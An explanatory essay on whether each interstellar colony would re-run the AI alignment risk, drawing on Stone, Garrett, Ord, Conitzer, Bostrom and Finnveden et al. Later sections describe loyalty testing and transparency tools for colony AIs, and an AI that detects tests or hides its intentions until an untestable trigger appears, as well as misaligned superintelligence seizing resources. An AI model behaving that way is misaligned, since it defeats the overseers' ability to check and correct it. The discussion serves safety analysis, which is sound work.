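# Whether Each Space Colony Would Face the AI Alignment Problem Again

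## The claim that every colony repeats the alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to build an AI system that reliably pursues what its makers, or the people it serves, intend. It is hard because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing down its goals line by line. They adjust the system over many trials toward behaviour that scores well on some measure, and it can score well for reasons they did not have in mind. The difference between what they intended and what the system learned may show only later, in a situation that the training never covered. Such a mistake is a nuisance in a weak system, but if the system is much more capable than the people overseeing it, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.

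A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans. Board games give some idea of the gap. An essay in Nautilus on how an AI might seize control describes AlphaZero, which DeepMind created in 2017. The program taught itself chess from scratch and surpassed the best humans and conventional programs in less time than a professional needs to play two games. The same algorithm did the same at Go in under eight hours. AlphaZero could only play games, but a superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, engineering, planning and persuasion. A misaligned superintelligence is one that pursues goals nobody intended. It could be dangerous without hating anyone, because most ambitious goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.

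Most writing about the danger of misaligned AI concerns one planet, but the question changes if people or their machines settle other star systems. Here, a colony is a self-governing settlement in another star system, whether its inhabitants are biological, digital or both. Some writers hold that even if Earth solves alignment or gets lucky, each colony it sends out runs the risk again, and that with enough colonies, one is bound to get it wrong.

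### Why AI would probably come before starships

Colonies can face the alignment problem "again" only if humanity has faced it before they leave, which is likely. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) compares the pace of progress in AI and space travel. AI depends largely on computation and data, and AI can help to improve AI, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and the harsh environment. Garrett notes predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and expects a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets to take many decades, possibly centuries.

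That comparison concerns planets around the Sun, and other stars are much harder to reach. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who gave a one-in-four chance that a crewed interstellar mission leaves by 2116 and a median departure date of 2248.

A reader of Stone's post thought the worry was moot because a superintelligence would exist long before any interstellar civilisation and would govern the expansion from the start. Stone agreed that superintelligence would come before an interstellar civilisation, but not necessarily before the first ship. AI that speeds up research could make interstellar travel possible while superintelligence was still some way off, and a single self-propagating mission might be enough to start the spread. Stone also conceded that faster ships launched later could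 probably catch up with the early ones. Powerful AI therefore very likely precedes colonies, but a colony's founders may still leave before anyone has a superintelligence, let alone an aligned one.

A government on Earth could not inspect a laboratory in another star system, or order it to stop in time to matter. A radio signal reaches Mars in minutes, but it takes more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, so a question and its answer take more than eight. Between distant parts of the galaxy, the delay is tens of thousands of years. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, observes that slow travel between settled planets would seem to rule out a federation that keeps the peace among them. Founders could send their laws with the colonists, perhaps with an AI to enforce them, but whoever applied those laws would have to do so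 locally.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim grew out of an argument about whether space is a refuge, not out of a founding paper. In November 2012 Elon Musk described a plan for a colony of 80,000 people on Mars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wanted* (2012), he reached that figure by assuming that about one person in 100,000 would want to go. On an internet forum where people discuss AI risk, members debated how much such a colony would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Several doubted that Mars would help against "unfriendly AI", the forum's name for misaligned superintelligence. One pointed out that an AI that cared only about a single green button on Earth would still have reason to control everything that might someday threaten the button.

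Another participant went further, arguing that an unfriendly AI that appeared centuries after cheap spaceflight could still overtake the settlers, because machines tolerate higher accelerations and multiply faster between launches. The participant added that more settlements would mean more chances for someone to build such an AI, so "space settlement could increase existential risk rather than reduce it".

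An immediate objection was that the chance depends on how many people work on AI, not how many places they work in. The replies gave two reasons why settlements might matter anyway. The first was that more room means more people, which is still about population. The second was that a community confined to Earth can coordinate, slowing down until it is confident and policing those who will not wait, whereas scattered groups separated by long journeys have no common police and may race to deploy their own supposedly safe AI before a rival deploys a dangerous one. This second reason depends on distance, so it is much stronger for settlements around different stars than for Earth and Mars, where a warning still arrives within the hour.

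Related worries about colonisation developed alongside this one. According to Stone, the novelist Charlie Stross suggested in a blog post that self-replicating probes could destroy a galactic civilisation, and that a single colony would be enough to release them. Émile Torres, writing in *Nautilus*, asked whether colonisation would lead to dystopia. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018) reproduces a passage in which Torres predicts that settlers will create their own cultures, languages and governments, and concludes that humanity's annihilation could become more likely in a colonised universe. Neither argument is specifically about alignment, but both, like the Mars comment, reverse the usual reasoning that dispersal protects humanity.

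In an April 2024 comment on Rendall's post, Stone combined these ideas into a list of assumptions. At the limits of technology, destruction beats defence. A single civilisation that creates one of the worst dangers, such as unaligned superintelligence, could put all life in the galaxy at risk. Central government across light-years would be extremely difficult because messages could take thousands of years. The more colonies there are, the more likely it is that one of them creates such a danger. Stone saw three options: expand and die out, stay home until someone works out how to govern a galaxy, or have independent AI systems watch every colony, which might turn into tyranny.

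The 2025 post is longer and covers many hazards, but its passage on AI contains the sentence closest to the claim. Stone writes that creating superintelligence "may always be an x-risk" (existential risk), even after people elsewhere in the universe have solved alignment. Stone roughly guessed that there was an 80 percent probability that a superintelligence could end a galactic civilisation.

The reasoning behind that sentence is mostly about weapons. Stone argues that a superintelligence bent on destruction would overpower a benevolent one, particularly if it did not care about its own survival. Stone says little about why a colony that starts with a working solution to alignment would fail to use it. The motive Stone considers likeliest for triggering a galactic disaster is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI built for that purpose, and faithful to it, would be catastrophic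 but not misaligned in the sense used here, because somebody intended its goal. Alignment failures and malicious acts both become more likely as the number of colonies grows, but a better alignment method prevents only the failures.

### Survivors or contagion

Garrett draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Stone, who sees each new colony as another chance for AI to go wrong. To explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations, Garrett proposes that AI destroys most of them within about 200 years, before they have spread beyond one planet. He therefore argues that spreading out is a defence, because if AI goes wrong on one world, others may survive and learn from the failure at once. He even suggests using separate planets as test beds, where people could study advanced AI without risking the whole species.

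Garrett and Stone could agree on every probability and still disagree. If there are many planets with independent outcomes, AI will very likely go well on at least one and very likely go badly on at least one. Garrett focuses on the first outcome and Stone on the second. Which one matters depends on whether a disaster can spread beyond the planet where it happened.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts the statistical argument for dispersal, that humanity may well last indefinitely if many places must all fall before it does and each place's chances are independent of the others'. But some risks are not independent. Ord names unaligned AI as one of two that are almost completely correlated, in a passage that Rendall quotes: "if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all." The other is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand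 at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. On Ord's view, settling more planets does not protect humanity from these risks. In a separate forum comment, he added that it makes things worse, at least for dangers that admit no defence, because a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would live through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk in every century. His example was vacuum collapse. The comparison in *The Precipice* does not settle whether misaligned AI is also a danger without a defence.

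### The argument in numbered steps

The argument below fills in several steps that the forum posts leave unstated, and it uses the following terms. An inherited system is an AI that a colony receives from its founders and runs unchanged. A modified system is an inherited one that the colony has retrained, extended or otherwise altered, and a new system is one that the colony builds itself. An alignment attempt is one deployment of a modified or new system that is powerful enough to be dangerous if misaligned. The failure rate is the probability that one alignment attempt produces a misaligned superintelligence.

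1. Colonies make new AI. Sooner or later most of them put modified or new systems into use, and so make alignment attempts of their own.
2. Each attempt has some chance of failure. The failure rate may be small, but it does not fall to zero.
3. The attempts are sufficiently independent. One colony's success does not guarantee the next colony's.
4. The number of attempts is huge.
5. Therefore at least one attempt, somewhere, almost certainly produces a misaligned superintelligence.

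Step 5 follows from the four before it by ordinary probability, as small chances compound over many trials. It says nothing yet about anyone outside the unlucky colony. For that the argument needs a separate premise:

6. One failure harms the others. A misaligned superintelligence in one star system can destroy or conquer colonies elsewhere, or otherwise ruin their future.

Nearly all the disagreement is about the premises, one of which is that colonies make new AI. A colony that arrives with an aligned superintelligence might have no reason to build another, and could run the same system for as long as its star lasts. Stone has since allowed that people might send the same AI to every star, in which case the copies might all do roughly the same thing. But a colony may want abilities that its founders' system lacks, or distrust a system that follows its founders' wishes. The inherited AI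 might also design a more capable successor, and the colony would then be making an alignment attempt that no human engineer had started.

The failure rate is harder to argue about because nobody has measured one for superintelligence, even on Earth. Some of Stone's critics expect very capable AI to arrive well before colonies multiply, leaving plenty of time to work out safeguards if the first alignment succeeds. Stone also leaves open the possibility that people or their descendants could become so wise that they would have zero probability of setting off a galactic catastrophe. A colony with a proven method and an aligned assistant is better placed than the people who made the first attempt. The size of that advantage matters because even a low failure rate may be too high across millions of attempts.

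The assumption that colonies' risks are independent is open to dispute. If every colony runs the same design, a hidden flaw could bring all of them down, which engineers call a common-cause failure, while a sound design would work everywhere. Stone concedes this in a footnote to a later post: if one program ran every star system, the chance of a galactic disaster would be very close to either 0 or 1. Shared designs therefore replace many small gambles with one large one. This doesn't make colonies safe, but it removes the near-certainty in step 5, which came from the number of separate gambles.

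If people settle the galaxy, the large number of colonies is the least contested premise. Stone writes of hundreds of millions of independent star systems. But the argument depends on the number of alignment attempts, and there would be very few if colonies kept the AI systems they inherited. One colony that retrained its AI every decade could make more attempts than a thousand that never did.

In Stone's 2025 post, the claim that one colony's failure would harm the others rests on the belief that attackers win in the end, which Stone called a minority view among the people consulted. Several commenters thought space was more likely to be defence-dominant, meaning that a star system is easier to protect than to conquer or destroy from outside, and Stone has since moved toward their position. Rendall doubts Ord's claim for another reason. A misaligned AI that spreads as information needs someone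 to receive it, and some colonies would deliberately cut themselves off, partly for fear of receiving one. If he is right, a misaligned superintelligence could be almost certain to appear somewhere and still leave much of the galaxy alone.

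## When a colony would need a new AI system

Settlers can run the AI they inherited, modify it, or build a new one. An inherited system may carry a flaw from home, but running it unchanged introduces no new design that could fail. Modifying it or building a new one does, so it makes more sense to count alignment attempts than colonies.

### What counts as an attempt

An alignment attempt requires a system powerful enough to be dangerous, so most of a colony's software doesn't count. Settlers who train a small program to forecast flares on their star have built a new AI but have not made an alignment attempt. Extra hardware is harder to classify, because running the same program on more processors doesn't change its goals but may let it do things that nobody could observe in testing. A large enough increase in hardware is best treated as a modification.

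Some updates from the founders would create a new AI system. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would enforce a short list of rules and receive policy updates from legitimate authorities elsewhere. If the founders send a complete system that they have already run for centuries, and the colony runs it unchanged, it is still an inherited system. But if they send a patch for an AI that has since learned from local experience, nobody has run that combination before, so switching it on is a new attempt at alignment.

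A single decision can also lead to many attempts. In recursive self-improvement, an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that struggled to agree on whether the term covers processes in which people still carry out some of the steps, or in which they only supply hardware and approve proposals. He treats the decision to begin as the press of a button, but calls this a convenient abstraction, because there may be no sharp moment of decision unless people create one by defining a red line. If settlers press the button once and get a chain of ten dangerous successors, each designing the next, they have made ten attempts.

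### Why settlers might replace the AI they brought

Colonists who left before anyone had a superintelligence have the clearest reason to upgrade, because the AI on board will soon be out of date. People at home could send them a better one by radio but could not help much with installing it. If home is 500 light-years away, the reply to a question about a fault takes a thousand years to arrive, so settlers who cannot wait that long will fix it themselves.

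Colonists who bring a superintelligence with them need less advice, and their reasons for replacing it are more likely to be political. Forethought's nightwatchman, for example, would need a decisive advantage over everyone else in the star system, and it might have to monitor every large industrial facility there. Forethought concedes that some people would find this incompatible with freedom, self-determination or privacy. The first settlers might accept the arrangement as a condition of the voyage, but their descendants would have had no say in it. Forethought also expects settled star systems to diverge slowly from their parent civilisations through cultural change. Later generations could come to see an AI faithful to the founders as foreign rule. If the colony then split into factions, each might want its own version of the AI, and each retrained version would be a separate attempt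 at alignment.

New local problems are a fairly weak reason for a colony to build a new AI system if it already has a superintelligence. An unfamiliar planet will certainly pose questions that nobody on Earth thought to train an AI for, but a superintelligence should be able to work out most of the answers, or build narrow tools that are too weak to count as attempts. New problems are a stronger reason if the colony's AI is less capable.

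Competition can make replacement attractive even to people who think it dangerous. Conitzer models two parties that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the party that does it and causes expected damage *r* to both. If the damage adds up when both start, and *r* is 3/4, each party does better by 1/4 if it starts, whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party ends up with −1/2 if both start but would get 0 if neither did. If *r* is 3/2, the expected damage to the party that starts is greater than its benefit, so neither should start.

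The result changes if the two attempts would succeed or fail together, so that a second adds no danger. With *r* still at 3/2, a party whose rival has started gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by holding back, so abstaining makes sense only if the other side abstains too. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up both lighting candles out of habit, having always lit small ones before only large ones were available. Similarly, a colony that had upgraded its AI every few years without trouble could make a dangerous upgrade out of habit.

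In the model, both parties suffer the damage from a failure, so it best fits rivals within one star system. It fits distant colonies only if a failure in one can also harm the other.

### Why they might keep it

If the inherited system already runs industry and medicine as well as anyone wants, a successor offers little and could cost everything.

The inherited AI might itself warn that a stronger successor could be misaligned. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI considering whether to build a stronger AI faces the same alignment problem as people do. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI then starts taking apart the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the successor an exact copy of the goal might not help. If each AI values only the paper clips it makes itself, the two are competitors, and the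 stronger one has reason to eliminate the weaker. Salib therefore expects an AI that can improve itself, and can see the danger, to wait until it also knows how to align the result.

Salib writes about AIs that protect their own goals, but an aligned AI would have the same reason to protect the colony's. That reason disappears once the AI knows how to align a successor, or wrongly believes that it does. It also barely applies to modest improvements that don't change the AI's goals, such as a faster version of the same program. And settlers can ignore the AI's advice. Salib accepts that an arms race might produce improvements that every AI involved would rather avoid, though he thinks AIs could cooperate to resist such pressure more easily than people can. Such cooperation would presumably be harder across light-years.

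Upgrading may also stop because there is nothing much better to upgrade to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) refers to a theoretical ceiling on AI, the "Universal AI limit", and physical limits would probably bind long before that. If each upgrade doubled the amount of matter the AI ran on, then even starting from a single atom, about 190 upgrades would use up every atom in a star like the Sun. Better programs could extract more from the same hardware for a while, but a thousand large upgrades in a row seem implausible. *From AGI to ASI* also mentions that trouble with alignment may itself slow the growth of capability, because people cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems. This would happen much earlier than physical limits would bind.

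Colonies that leave later may have less reason to replace their AI. Forethought suggests that it may be better to delay expansion until humanity is near technological maturity, when it has almost every technology that physics allows. The purpose is to learn which dangers the nightwatchmen must guard against, but colonies would also inherit an AI with little room for improvement. Settlers could still want an AI that served different values, and the replacement would be just as powerful as the original.

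Rendall imagines some settlements renouncing modern technology and a cataclysm returning others to Neolithic conditions. These colonies would not try to build a new AI system unless they recovered the ability.

### People or places

The forum objection that the problem depends on people rather than places is partly right. Ten laboratories that each deploy a powerful new system make ten attempts at alignment, whether they share a city or orbit different stars. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety to save time. It finds that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. This result does not require the teams to be far apart.

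But once AI does the work, the number of people is a poor measure of how many attempts a colony could make to build a new AI. Conitzer gave an ordinary commercial AI a single high-level prompt to train as large a language model as it could. It trained a small one from scratch without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried out and evaluated several. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, largely because an ordinary user gets so little computing power. A colony with an inherited superintelligence and the energy of a star would not have that limit, so ten thousand settlers could make as many attempts as ten billion, if they chose to.

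Who can stop an attempt matters more. Ord made this point in the forum comment on vacuum collapse, where he was inclined to think that a larger population does not have the same effect as more settled star systems. A well-governed star system can restrain its most careless citizen, but a galaxy may be only as safe as its most careless star system. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might therefore double the chance of a disaster, while doubling one system's population need not double the chance that it causes one.

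Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) present the same reasoning more formally in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider several well-meaning agents, any one of which can launch a project that affects them all. Each agent estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one agent wrongly approves a harmful project, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

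Suppose that the project's true value is −1 and that the agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent acting alone goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents deciding separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is about 97 percent. If the four instead averaged their estimates and acted on the average, the chance would fall to about 2 percent, even though each agent's judgement is the same and only the number of separate decisions has changed. Settling more star systems increases the number of separate decisions, because no colony can wait centuries for the others' views or enforce its own on them.

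Colonies too far apart to communicate could still avoid the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues show that agents who cannot communicate can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of their model, four such agents should each go ahead only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 1, rather than above zero. A colony could follow that rule without hearing from anyone, but it would need a rough idea of how many others faced the same choice, and the rule would work as intended only if they followed it too.

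The objection is therefore right that places do not create risk by themselves. In a footnote, Stone similarly attributes the danger to a huge population combined with the distances that divide it into independent civilisations. A badly governed colony with ten rival laboratories could make more attempts than ten colonies that each kept their AI under firm control.

### One hundred million colonies

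If people settled 100 million star systems and each colony lasted a million years, the number of alignment attempts would depend almost entirely on what the colonies did with the AI systems they inherited.

| What each colony does | Attempts per colony | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Never modifies its AI | 0 | 0 |
| Modifies it once | 1 | 100 million (10<sup>8</sup>) |
| Upgrades it every thousand years | 1,000 | 100 billion (10<sup>11</sup>) |

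One upgrade every thousand years is slow compared with the present, when AI developers release new models several times a year. On the other hand, upgrades could end early if AI capability has a ceiling. If every colony stopped after twenty upgrades, the total would be 2 billion upgrades.

These totals do not show how many independent risks the colonies take. If home designed each upgrade and sent it as a patch to every colony, the 100 billion attempts in the last row would involve only 1,000 patches, and one bad patch could ruin many colonies together. A thousand upgrades in one colony also differ from one upgrade in each of a thousand colonies, because each upgrade in a series starts from the result of the last. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), a theoretical analysis, concludes that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate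 exponentially over a series of self-modifications, while limited knowledge does not.

Some colonies would upgrade their AI more often than others, and the total number of attempts depends heavily on the few that upgrade most. Suppose that 99.9 percent of colonies never modified their AI, and that the remaining 100,000 upgraded every thousand years. Over a million years, those 100,000 would make 100 million attempts, as many as if every colony in the galaxy had modified its AI once.

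## Carrying an exact copy of an aligned AI to another star

If new risk comes from modifying an AI, settlers could take an exact copy of an aligned AI and never change it. For this to work, the file must stay intact through the journey and the centuries that follow, which is the easiest requirement to meet. The colony must also keep building machines that can run it, and the AI must keep behaving as it did at home.

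### Keeping a file identical

A computer stores a trained AI as a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Cosmic rays and ageing hardware occasionally flip a bit, and these errors would eventually ruin any file if nobody repaired them. Engineers therefore use digital error correction, which stores extra bits with the file and uses them to find and reverse the changes.

The simplest method is to keep three copies of each bit and use the majority value. Suppose each copy has a probability *p* = 10<sup>−6</sup> of flipping between one check and the next. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip. There are three possible pairs, so this probability is about 3*p*<sup>2</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Tripling the storage therefore makes errors more than 300,000 times rarer. At each check, the computer also resets any copy that differs from the other two. Without these repairs, flips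 would accumulate, and after a million checks more than 40 percent of the copies would be wrong.

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from an entire file. If the file changes, the number almost certainly changes too. A good 256-bit checksum would miss a random change only about once in 10<sup>77</sup>. A checksum cannot repair damage, so a colony would also need a good copy to restore from. The founders could send the checksum separately by radio, since it fits into 64 characters, and the settlers could compare it with one calculated from their own file when they arrived.

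The figure of 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> assumes that the copies fail independently. But a burst of radiation, a faulty power supply or a bug in the voting program might flip the same bit in two copies at once. If that happened to a given bit in only one interval out of a billion, it would cause about 300 times as many errors as independent flips would. Adding copies to the same computer would do little to prevent this, but keeping copies in separate buildings, or on separate moons, would help a great deal.

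Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, builds on these methods to argue that a civilisation could preserve its values for an extremely long time. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Writing preserves only a little of what its author thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A civilisation with AGI could instead store whole minds and consult them about new cases.

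Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution run by aligned AIs could pursue the same values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this is feasible but do not predict that anyone will do it. They are confident that the institution could store its values and defend itself, but less sure that its AIs would stay faithful to those values. They do not see distance as a major problem. If every expedition set out with stable values, settlements too far apart to communicate could all keep the original values, and they could carry a procedure for settling any differences if they met again.

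A reader of the forum version of *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden started from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day, and assumed that the copies of each bit would be corrected by majority vote every day. A single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4 percent chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still end up with about a million errors. With five copies, it would have a 99.99 percent chance of having no errors.

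He then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole site. Five sites, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any given day and each replaced within a day, would have a 99.96 percent chance of never all being down at once. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The reader wondered whether a civilisation that used 96 percent of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection. A colony's AI would surely be one of them.

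### Copying the machines

A colony that lasts a million years must replace its computers many times. Finnveden's estimate assumes that somebody does this, and he notes that error correction cannot recover data from a hard drive that has lost all its magnetism. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) raises two problems for machines that copy themselves around other stars. Their materials would age during a voyage of 10,000 years or more, and they would have to reproduce an entire chain of industrial processes on arrival.

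Most of the work on copying errors in space concerns self-replicating machines called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann. A probe would land on an asteroid or moon, mine it, and build more probes to send onward. Astronomers have mainly used the idea to ask why no alien probes have turned up here, which is part of the Fermi paradox. The models don't cover AI, but they are relevant to a colony's AI because it depends on machinery.

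Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that self-replicating probes degrade over successive generations. He compares them to ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins. Ribosomes are themselves partly protein, so a faulty ribosome may help build the next generation of ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation is worse than the last, until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

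In Kowald's toy model, a probe of generation *n* retains a fraction *q*<sup>*n*</sup> of its original function. He sets *q* at 0.95, so function falls 5 percent with each generation. Replication takes 500 years at first, slows as function declines, and stops when function drops to 10 percent. With stars five light-years apart, this happens after 45 generations and 225 light-years. The probes cover their first 100 light-years in 29,000 years but take 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

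Correcting errors in the file does not solve this problem, because Kowald's errors come from cutting, welding and assembling parts. He points out that they build up "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery, an engineer, replies that precision measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality over the generations. This seems right in principle, because a factory can measure each part against an intact blueprint instead of relying on its parent's worn tools as the standard of accuracy. It can also rebuild its clocks and rulers from physical constants, which are the same around every star.

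Kowald accepts that a probe without this fault is possible, but argues that nobody would bother to build one, because precision takes time and its designers would want results within their own lifetimes. That may be true of explorers who send out a probe and wait for news, but settlers would depend on their factories and so have more reason to take the time. If he is right about colonies too, the result would be fewer colonies rather than more misaligned AI, because his probes stop working and don't acquire new goals.

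A case closer to misalignment would be copying errors that turn some probes into predators, which take other probes apart for materials. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tests this possibility by applying the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard ecological model of predators and prey, to a network of 500 stars. In his simulations, the two populations rise and fall or settle into a balance, and large numbers of the original probes survive. He therefore rejects predation as an explanation for why we have not found aliens.

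The original probes fare worse in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* by Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), who note that a mutated probe could still mine asteroids and so would not starve when its prey became scarce. With that change to the equations, the predators drive the originals extinct and spread in their place. In the paper's example, originals mutate into predators at one-hundredth of the rate at which they multiply, but a single mutation at the start would have the same effect.

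Neither model shows that such mutations would happen. Forgan gives no copying error rate and starts his simulations with predators already present. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), which he co-wrote six years earlier, calls it reasonable to assume that designers would protect probes from harmful mutations at least as well as evolution protects living things. Chen and colleagues assume that errors are unavoidable even with correction, and their mutation rate is an illustration rather than an estimate.

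Error correction works much better here than as an answer to Kowald, because it can keep the blueprint from changing. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, notes that the physicist Frank Tipler suggested a simple checksum might prevent any mutated probe from ever functioning. Wiley estimates that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. The comparison is loose, but the case for a checksum doesn't depend on it. Even if all 100 billion new probes had randomly damaged blueprints, a 256-bit checksum would be expected to catch every one.

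The protection works only if the probe runs the check and obeys the result. Chen and colleagues advise against a code that shuts down a mutated probe, because linking a probe's ability to recognise its own kind with its ability to gather resources might let one mutation damage both. But they want the probes to keep multiplying, even if they mutate. Founders who want every colony to run the same aligned AI would rather lose a probe than let it continue with an altered AI.

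Exact copying also makes it hard for natural selection to work on the copies. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) argues that things do not evolve merely because they replicate. Selection that adds up over time needs, among other things, a continuing supply of new variation. Error correction removes copying errors as a source of variation, but learning is another source.

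### Identical code and identical behaviour

A colony's AI might start from the founders' file and run the settlement for 300 years. The file in the vault would still match its checksum, but the AI running the colony would have learned the local geology, the settlers' politics and thousands of ways of getting things done. Error correction would ensure that the computers recorded these changes accurately, but it wouldn't check whether the changes were good.

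Finnveden and colleagues think that the danger depends on how the AI stores its goals. If the goals sit in a separate part of the system, the AI can learn while that part stays fixed. Human values, by contrast, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so a new experience can shift them. If an AI's values are similarly spread out, learning may occasionally change them too.

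Even a separately stored goal can become unclear. Suppose the founders told the AI to protect the human beings in its care, and some settlers later replaced most of their bodies with machinery or moved their minds into computers. The wording of the instruction would be the same, but the AI would have to decide whether it still covered those settlers. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, which happens when an AI's picture of the world changes and a goal stated in terms of the old picture no longer has a clear meaning.

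One way to prevent drift is to prevent learning. Ellery and Eiben's *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019), a paper on controlling self-replicating machines, proposes fixing the connection strengths in their neural networks so that they cannot learn while they work. This might suit a mining robot, but an AI that has to govern a colony for centuries would almost certainly need to learn. It could store new facts in a separate record and leave its trained network unchanged, but its behaviour would still change with what it read in that record.

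Even if the AI never learned anything new, it could behave in ways that nobody had seen before, because a colony will give it inputs that the founders never tried. An AI that reliably obeyed one government at home might face two rival governments around another star, each with a plausible claim to legitimacy. If a flaw shows up in one situation in a million, a test of 100,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

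Keeping a colony's AI unmodified is therefore harder than it sounds. If learning changes the AI's goals, the colony ends up with a modified system that nobody decided to create and nobody tested before switching it on.

### Asking the original

Finnveden and colleagues suggest using the stored original as a judge. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a decision. The copy has not been working for centuries, so it has had little chance to drift. It could still be swayed by how the case is described, so for important decisions the institution would start many copies and give each a different summary, varying the order of the evidence and arguments. The copies could then compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief the next batch.

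A sensible AI should sometimes change its mind when it learns something new, so the institution would need a way to tell drift from reasonable changes. It could check whether an experienced AI's wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly. It could give the original an honest summary of the experienced AI's reasoning and see whether the original concludes that the experienced AI has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Or it could check whether the verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order of the arguments.

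If the copies cannot agree, the institution could choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best, and keep its AIs away from whatever caused the trouble. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy, or even technological progress. That would be a major sacrifice for most colonies, and Finnveden and colleagues don't recommend it, but they mention it to show that stability would remain possible.

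The experienced AIs would also need regular loyalty tests. Testers could observe how a copy of an AI behaved in a simulated crisis or when it discovered a plot against the institution. They could also reset the AI often to a state they had already tested. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the AI doing it and veto anything dangerous. Testers might also use transparency tools, which are designed to read an AI's beliefs and intentions from its internal computations. An AI trying to work out whether it was in a test would be a warning sign.

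These tests work best when the testers are at least as capable as the AI, because they can then spot any clue that would reveal to the AI that it is being tested. If the AI were a superintelligence, the settlers could not meet this condition, but other copies of the AI could. A colony that keeps the inherited system therefore always has testers as capable as the system itself, an advantage it loses when it builds a more capable AI.

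Some inputs cannot be tested because nobody can produce them in advance. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the two prime factors of a large number. Testers cannot find these factors, but if someone ever showed them to the AI, it could confirm them by multiplying. An AI that wanted to hide its intentions could behave well until it saw them. Several centuries of events in a colony would also be difficult to simulate in full. For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues propose using the transparency tools and adding supervision whenever the AI meets something it knows to be unprecedented. They think the tools would more likely than not become good enough if an institution invested heavily in them.

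Overall, they judge it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, if it dominated its surroundings and could pay for all the testing. A small, divided or impatient colony might eliminate much less drift. They also prefer a central authority for interpreting complicated goals, partly because separate interpreters might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. Colonies many light-years apart could not refer hard cases to a common authority, so each would need its own.

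### The dispute over what error correction can reach

Critics on AI safety forums object to relying so heavily on error correction. A flipped bit is a precisely defined error that a spare copy can repair. A virus may consist of intact bits, so finding one requires a different method. Harmful behaviour by a neural network is harder still to define, because it depends on how the network interacts with the world. On this view, success at one level is little evidence of success at the next, and small unnoticed effects of an AI's activity could accumulate until they push it away from its original purpose.

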